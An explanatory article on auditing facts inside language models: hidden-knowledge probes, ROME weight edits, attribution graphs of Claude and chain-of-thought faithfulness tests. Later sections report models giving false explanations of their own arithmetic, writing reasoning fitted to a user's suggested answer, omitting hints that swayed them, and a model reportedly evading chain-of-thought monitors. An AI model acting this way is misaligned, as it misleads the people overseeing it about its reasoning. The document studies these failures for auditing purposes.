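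Average scores hide some of these differences. *PROOF* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 18 deployed models under varying conditions, such as different wordings and false hints. Models with a good average could still have weak areas, and their individual answers could change even when the ranking of the models stayed the same. These results are a reason for caution about the 1,000 statements the GPTKB team sampled from each version, which are weak evidence about any one subject.

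### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

All these methods rely on what a model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inside-Out* whether a model's activations contain facts that its answers leave out. Engineers deliberately train some models to conceal facts, but nobody had tried to hide these.

The researchers gave about 1,700 questions to each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, made by Meta, Mistral and Google. Each question was about someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong.

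They then measured knowledge by how well a method ranks the answers:

K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A method that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets K = 1. Gekhman and colleagues compared external and internal methods. The external methods used only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as how likely it is to produce the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method was a linear probe, trained on other questions, that used the model's activations for a question together with a proposed answer.

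One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Google's model, Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Right? | Chance of producing it | Chance of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
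| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them puts the right answer higher in three pairs, so K = 3/8. Asking the model to verify the answers gives 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but a perfect ranking doesn't require high confidence. Its score for the best answer is only 0.465, and "Volvo" scores barely higher than "BMW Group".

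Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external method's (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama, largely because Llama did well when asked to verify answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Repeating GPTKB's questions, even a thousand times, would therefore not bring out every fact that can be recovered from a model. But Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so some of the "hidden" facts might have come out with different wording. They also tested only fairly small models, and the gap may differ in larger ones. As with any probe, the result doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

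The method is also of limited use for compiling a list. The probe can only rank answers it is given, and in these hardest cases the model never generated the right one, so the researchers had to add it. When they used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the share reached 32%. An auditor also needs access to the activations, which OpenAI doesn't provide for the models behind GPTKB.

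## The Eiffel Tower edit: locating and changing one fact in a network

Correcting an entry in GPTKB changes the list but not the model that produced it. To correct the model, someone has to change its weights. In 2022, researchers from MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion altered one matrix of weights in a language model, and the model began to write about the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome. They chose a false fact because the model was very unlikely to have learned it in training, so any sign of it probably came from the edit.

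Some rule-based systems set a high standard for judging such a correction, because they carry it through to every conclusion that depends on it.

### Withdrawing a premise

A truth maintenance system is a program that records why each statement is in a knowledge base. Jon Doyle described one in 1979. Whenever the inference engine derives a statement, the system notes which other statements that step used. Suppose an engine has one rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and another that French law applies to anything in France. Its records might look like this:

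1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. (premise)
2. Paris is in France. (premise)
3. The Eiffel Tower is in France. (from 1 and 2)
4. French law applies at the Eiffel Tower. (from 3)

If someone withdraws statement 1, statement 3 loses its support, so the system withdraws it too, and then statement 4. Statement 2 stays because it never depended on statement 1. If statement 3 had also had other support, such as a register of French monuments, 3 and 4 would both have stayed. Once someone adds that the tower is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy, the engine can derive that the tower is in Italy.

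An auditor can also follow the records backwards, from statement 4 to the two premises behind it. In 1977, Stallman and Sussman used this method in a program that traced a contradiction to the assumptions behind it and withdrew one of them. The records don't show which assumption is false, so a person may still have to decide.

### Corrupting a question and restoring the answer

A network has no such records, so the researchers first had to find out which parts of it mattered for a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the method has three steps:

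1. **Clean run:** run the model normally, and record its activations and the probability it gives to "Paris".
2. **Corrupted run:** add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject. The model now has little to show which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. **Restored run:** repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer put back the activations from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual, and see how far the probability recovers.

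The researchers repeated the third step for every combination of token and layer. A large recovery means the restored activations carry information that leads to the right answer.

The researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one. Recovery was strongest in the late layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there, and at the last token of the subject's name, well before the end of the prompt. Restoring a single set of activations at that subject token, at about the 15th layer, raised the average probability to 15.0%. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raised it to 19.5%, so the most important layer varied between facts.

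To find out what happened at the earlier place, Meng and colleagues repeated the trace with the feed-forward blocks at that token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers now had much less effect, while restoring them in higher layers still worked. The effect of restoring the lowest layers therefore depended on the feed-forward blocks in between. They proposed that these blocks take in the subject and output facts about it, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

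Not every fact fitted the pattern. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows" rather than the last part of the name. For some low-confidence answers, no part of the subject's name stood out.

### The weight update

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first produces the outputs of the block's neurons, and the second turns those outputs into the numbers that the block adds to the token's activations. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix as a memory. The neuron outputs act as a key that identifies the subject, and multiplying them by the matrix gives a value that holds facts about that subject. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the matrix so that the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieves a new value.

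To get the key, they ran the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Eiffel Tower", and averaged the neuron outputs at the last token. To get the value, they searched for a block output that made the model complete the prompt with "Rome". The search also penalised changes in how the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower would still be a tower. Neither step altered any weights. The update itself is:

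Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k is the key for the Eiffel Tower and v is the new value. Both are columns of numbers.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a large sample of text. It records which kinds of keys are common. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.
- Λ is a column of numbers. It is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that the edit closes the gap exactly.

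The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. The derivation assumes that W already fits the existing keys K and values V as well as any matrix can, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ should fit those pairs as closely as possible while satisfying Ŵk = v exactly. Minimising the squared error under this condition gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Substituting the update into Ŵk = v gives Λ.

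Real keys have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The value (1, 0) stands for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. The key for the Louvre is (1, 0) and the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1). The matrix W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it returns Paris for both. Suppose the sample of text contains the Louvre's key four times and an obscure subject's key, (0, 1), once. Then C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1).

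1. C⁻¹k = (1/4, 1), because C⁻¹ divides the first entry by 4.
2. kᵀC⁻¹k = 1 × 1/4 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
3. v − Wk = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
4. Λ = (−1, 1) / 1.25 = (−0.8, 0.8).
5. Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (−0.2, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8).
6. Adding this to W gives Ŵ, with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8).

The edited matrix turns the tower's key (1, 1) into (0, 1), which is Rome. It turns the Louvre's key into (0.8, 0.2), which is still mostly Paris. Without C, the Louvre's output would have been (0.5, 0.5), halfway to Rome. C protects common keys by moving more of the disturbance onto rare ones, so the output for the obscure subject changes from (0, 0) to (−0.8, 0.8). The update is called rank-one because all the rows in step 5 are multiples of a single row.

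### Trains from Berlin to Rome

The researchers made the Eiffel Tower edit in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model suggested taking a train to Rome. It also placed the tower across from the Vatican. Neither prompt repeated the sentence used for the edit.

For a larger test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. They scored each edit by comparing the probabilities of the new answer and the old one. The new answer should be more likely for the edited prompt and for rewordings of it. The old answer should remain more likely for similar subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

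| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning here means further training on the new statement, while MEND uses a second network to calculate the change in weights. Both inserted the fact but also changed the answers for many similar subjects, which ROME mostly avoided. The scores can overstate success because an edit can pass if the new answer is more likely than the old one, even when the model would write something else.

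On their project web page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it. For comparison, they edited the attention weights at the later of the two places tracing had identified. The model then often gave the new answer to the original prompt but failed on reworded prompts. This supports their view that the earlier place has more to do with the fact and the later one with the choice of words.

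A successful edit can also introduce new errors. After the team changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim nobody had inserted. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence. A truth maintenance system would have withdrawn the conclusions that depended on Curie's field being physics, and would not have replaced them until someone supplied new premises.

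### Prompts that don't name the tower

The edit works mainly in one direction. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests, mostly on GPT-2. The edited model wrote about Rome when a prompt named the Eiffel Tower, but when a prompt asked about Rome's landmarks without naming the tower, it responded as it had before the edit. Given prompts about Paris, it could still place the tower there.

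The same happened with people. After the author changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model still answered French when the prompt referred to her by a film she had appeared in. In another test, the author changed the model's stored fact that cheese is made from milk. The edit didn't affect answers about "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it sometimes affected answers about cheddar and other cheeses. The author says the results depended a lot on the prompt, so these are examples rather than measurements.

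The formula helps to explain why the edit misses some prompts about the tower and affects some other subjects. The edit is tied to the key that the model computes at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". A prompt without those words doesn't produce that key, so it won't retrieve the new value. A subject with a similar key retrieves part of that value, as the Louvre did in the example with two numbers.

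Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact with the Space Needle as its subject, so changing both takes two edits. GPT-4.1 showed a similar weakness when it could name a man's wife but could not name that woman's husband.

### Editing away from where the fact is

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit based on tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also shows where to edit an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and tried editing each one at nine different layers. For every fact and layer, they calculated two scores:

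tracing effect = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

edit success = (Q after − Q before) / (1 − Q before)

P is the probability of the true answer in each run of the trace, and Q is the probability of the new, false answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means full recovery for the trace and complete success for the edit.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if an editor has to change a fact where the model stores it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

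ROME's high success rate may partly explain this result. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, where the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One task was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer, and knowing where tracing had located the fact hardly helped with that either.

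They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others, because each layer adds to the same running total. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation directly.

The two teams' findings are compatible. Meng and colleagues used tracing to select the last token of the subject, and their edits did work better there on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, but object to how the layer is chosen for a particular fact. They tested short English prompts on models with no more than 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

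### Prince's new brother

An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. They built tests from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four of the six kinds of test, with average accuracy for GPT-2 XL.

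| What should hold after the edit | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| Prince is also Carminowe's sibling | 26.5% | 39.1% |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9% | 17.0% |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 37.7% | 13.6% |
| Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6% | 34.4% |

A fifth test used other names for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, and accuracy was at least 86.8% for every model and method. The sixth checked whether the edited model still listed Prince's existing siblings, and results varied widely.

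Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these failures, because the researchers counted only edits that had succeeded on the original prompt and only test questions for which the model already had the relevant facts before the edit. The methods that change weights still averaged between 38% and 66% across the models. Two of the tests in the table require multi-step inference, which causal tracing of a single fact doesn't follow.

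Facts about popular subjects were particularly difficult. When ROME edited GPT-J, the model drew the right logical consequences in 53.8% of tests on random facts but only 5.5% of tests on facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. The Eiffel Tower is surely such a subject, so a convincing paragraph about trains to Rome is weak evidence of what else the model would write.

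In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases. It declined to answer in 45%, with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. An auditor who searched only for the old fact would therefore have missed most of the failures.

A much simpler method left the weights unchanged and put the new fact before each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points with LLaMA and by more than 10 with GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. An assistant that looks facts up in an external store supplies a corrected entry in much the same way. With this method, however, GPT-3 drew the right logical consequences of recent facts in only 33.3% of tests, partly because it often declined to answer.

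### Checking a correction

These experiments used models released between 2019 and 2023, so their percentages don't carry over to current chat assistants. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites several newer methods. One, ChainEdit, spreads an edit to related facts using logical rules, similar to the explicit rules of an inference engine. Another, MEMIT-Merge, deals with conflicts between several edits to the same subject. Such conflicts can arise because the key in ROME's formula depends on the subject, so a batch of edits that changes both the tower's city and its architect may require the matrix to return two different values for one key.

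*Believe It or Not* (2025) is about how deeply language models believe the facts that researchers implant in them. A model might readily repeat an implanted fact but abandon it when a user objects or when a longer calculation depends on it. Someone checking a correction should therefore test more than the edited sentence. For the tower, that means asking the model what stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris, which country's laws apply at the tower, and whether it is sure.

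It also makes sense to ask the edited model whether Paris is still a correct answer, since Davidson and colleagues found that a model may accept both the old fact and the new one. The questions are worth repeating with a chain of thought, which helped Gemma-2-9B get around the components that Elhelo and colleagues had disabled.

A successful edit shows that changing one matrix is enough to change what the model writes about a subject across many wordings, while leaving what it writes about most similar subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues could not have done this if each fact were stored so evenly across the network that no small change could single it out.

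The edit's success doesn't show that the old fact was in the edited matrix, or that the edit removed it. An engineer working on ONCOCIN could have changed the dose it recommended for a patient by adding an "initial" rule, which the engine tries before any other. The old rule would still have been in the knowledge base and would have applied whenever the new one didn't, but an auditor could have found it by reading the list of rules. An auditor of the edited language model has to rely on its answers. The model put the tower back in Paris when prompts didn't name it, which suggests that the old association was still in the weights.

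## The capital of the state containing Dallas: tracing one inference inside Claude

The Eiffel Tower edit changed a single fact, but many questions require a model to combine several. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an attempt to trace one such combination from start to finish. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

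A rule-based assistant would find the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same word, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model took. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both routes in the same answer.

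### A stand-in made of features

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network that uses features to do the job of Claude's feed-forward blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this network a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it can replace the block.

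"Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features at layers 1, 2 and 3, and each D is a matrix of weights. Training shrinks the gap between the predicted and real outputs, and also penalises the network for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

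To label a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it and looks for what they have in common. The labels are approximate. One of the features labeled "Texas" in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the legal part doesn't matter for this prompt.

### From features to a graph

The stand-in makes errors, which build up from layer to layer. To study a prompt, the researchers run Claude on it and add an error term wherever the two networks differ. They also copy the attention shares and some scaling factors from Claude's run and hold them fixed. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that both networks reach the answer in the same way.

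With attention and scaling fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the link

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and an error term contributes 0.2. The total input to "say Austin" is 2.0, and 60% of it comes from "Texas".

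The features and their links form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes those that matter least to the answer. It scores a path by multiplying the shares along it. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With these shares in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

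B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two links, A³ paths of three, and so on. Removing the weakest parts typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

The result can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. The researchers group features that play similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. For the Dallas prompt, this left a diagram with a few main links:

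- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin".
- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

The first three links are the two-step inference, and the last is the shortcut.

### Swapping Texas for California

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph on Claude itself. They chose their labels and groups first, then suppressed one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

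For the main test, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Unlike the Eiffel Tower edit, this intervention did not change the model's weights and affected only that run.

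Other swaps also changed the answer, although some replacement features that didn't represent American states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the computation the prompt had set up.

The swap is good evidence that the model used something like "Texas" on the way to "Austin". If the model had only memorised the sentence, changing an intermediate step wouldn't have produced the right answer about California. The tests are less informative about the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried changes at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they checked the direction of the effects more than their exact size. The technique also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the features at early layers, so the change in the model's answer is the strongest evidence.

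### Three prompts in four

MYCIN's HOW command read from a stored record, but researchers have to reconstruct Claude's steps, and they often fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, and they call these cases a biased sample covering only a small fraction of what the model does.

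Error terms are part of the trouble, because they have no inputs and no readable meaning. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so very roughly a fifth of what the feed-forward blocks did fell outside the features. The effect on an answer varies by prompt. In one example graph from a transcoder with 10 million features, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and 39% to error terms. When a request for malicious software used scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, and the team couldn't trace why Claude had refused.

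Ameisen and colleagues also tested the stand-in without its error terms, using a small research model with 18 layers. The stand-in predicted the same next token as that model half the time. The test excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict, so the figure would be higher for ordinary text.

Holding attention fixed leaves other steps out of the graph. When the researchers asked Claude what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that happened in the attention step, where the model selected which option to attend to. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how attention used them.

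The graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being off. Claude's features for being unable to answer a question are on by default, and features for well-known people, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. If the model invents a fact about someone whose name it recognises, an auditor would need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. To find these features, the researchers compared graphs for Michael Jordan and for "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognise.

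According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot the key steps of a good graph within ten minutes and usually understands the whole graph within one to two hours. Testing that understanding can take longer. At that rate, one person working full time could examine perhaps 1,000 answers a year, and most of the graphs would not yield a satisfying explanation.

### Shortened paths

A transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the stand-in and made the corresponding changes in the real model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for a long chain of effects.

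Letting features write to many layers at once can hide steps in the model's computation. In one prompt, the model had to name a country to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". A version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid a stage at which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other.

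*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a report on a one-week project posted on the forum LessWrong, examined this risk in a small artificial model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but explained it wrongly. The penalty for using many features encouraged this, because a shorter path can need fewer of them. The report also presents what it describes as preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models.

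This criticism casts more doubt on the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" than on the route through "Texas". A transcoder that tends to skip steps is unlikely to add "Texas" as a false intermediate step, and the swap to California supports that step independently. The direct route could be a real shortcut or a longer path that the transcoder shortened.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Dallas trace on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are private, but researchers have applied the method to open models. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes an attempt by Goodfire, an AI research company. Goodfire staff also worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Decode on a set of replications and extensions published by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Because Anthropic took part, this set isn't a fully independent check. The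 collaboration released transcoders for a Gemma model and for Llama 3.2 1B, so outsiders can test the technique on these models.

### Carrying the one

An auditor might hope to avoid all this work by asking the model how it reached its answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

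The attribution graph instead had two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a number near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same logic predicts, so the account isn't exact.

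The model used the same features to reach "95" in the short sum and in the conversation where it described carrying, so its false explanation wasn't due to a change of method. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to describe carrying from the many descriptions in its training text, while training adjusted its weights to get sums right by whatever means worked.

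The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, and the model in effect added 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998. Altering this feature to correct the model's arithmetic could therefore also change the dates in its references.

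Arithmetic also allowed an unusually strict check on the labels, because the team could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on passages of text. For example, they had thought the feature for 6 and 9 marked any sum ending in 5. Most subjects have no complete list of cases to test against, so such mistakes are harder to find.

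### When the working is written to fit the answer

The model answered the sum first and then explained how it had done it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use it to reach that answer, so one might expect it to reflect the model's reasoning more faithfully. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples.

In the first example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. Its written steps used the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did compute this. The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one, it claimed to use a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

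In the remaining example, the problem involved finding a cosine and then multiplying it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude's graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which Claude then presented as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, the model found the right answer despite a wrong suggestion.

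The written working for the cosine problem shows a calculation that leads to 4, but the division that produced 0.8 appears only in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find, so the examples don't show how often this happens or whether an auditor without that idea would have noticed it.

### Testing reasoning with hints

Hint tests need no access to activations, so researchers can run them on many models and questions. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The score is

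faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

If hints changed 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledged them in 80, for example, the rate would be 40%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tests several reasoning models, which are trained to write a chain of thought before they answer. It reports how often that reasoning acknowledged a hint when the hint had affected the answer, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model. Averaged over five types of hint, the rate was 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash, 66.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74.6% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, the highest of the models tested.

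How often models acknowledged the hints that influenced them depended as much on the type of hint as on the model. Across models, the rate averaged 73.8% for hints involving a grader but only 34.2% for hints that relied on pressure to be consistent. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that influenced it but 24.2% of the sycophancy hints, which invite a model to go along with someone else's opinion. An auditor who tested it only with grader hints would have thought it disclosed almost everything that influenced its answers.

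*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models. The paper suggests that training that uses fixed rules to reward correct answers may encourage faithful reasoning, but it presents this as a hypothesis, partly because some developers haven't published how they trained their models.

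These rates measure only whether a model mentions the hint. A model could mention it and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning, much as Claude misdescribed how it did addition. The results also depend on whether the judge counts a passing mention.

### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

AI companies monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour, which works only if the reasoning continues to reveal it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors.

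These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when told to more than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. All of these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

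There had been some warning of the decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now argues that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Words the model could say but doesn't

Anthropic had published one such method in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts in a model's activations that it is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each layer:

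scores = U × norm(J × h)

- h is the column of activations at one token and one layer.
- J is a matrix that records how a small change in h affects the final layer, at that token and later ones, on average over 1,000 prompts.
- norm is a rescaling step.
- U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token.

The averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in only one context. A high score for "spider" means that, across many kinds of text, activations like these tend to make the model write "spider" at some point.

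Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

The researchers repeated this with 50 similar two-step questions. The swap produced the answer that matched the new middle step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the two animals took effect earlier than swapping the two numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

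The lens can also follow longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top scores went to 21, then 42, then 49, the correct answer.

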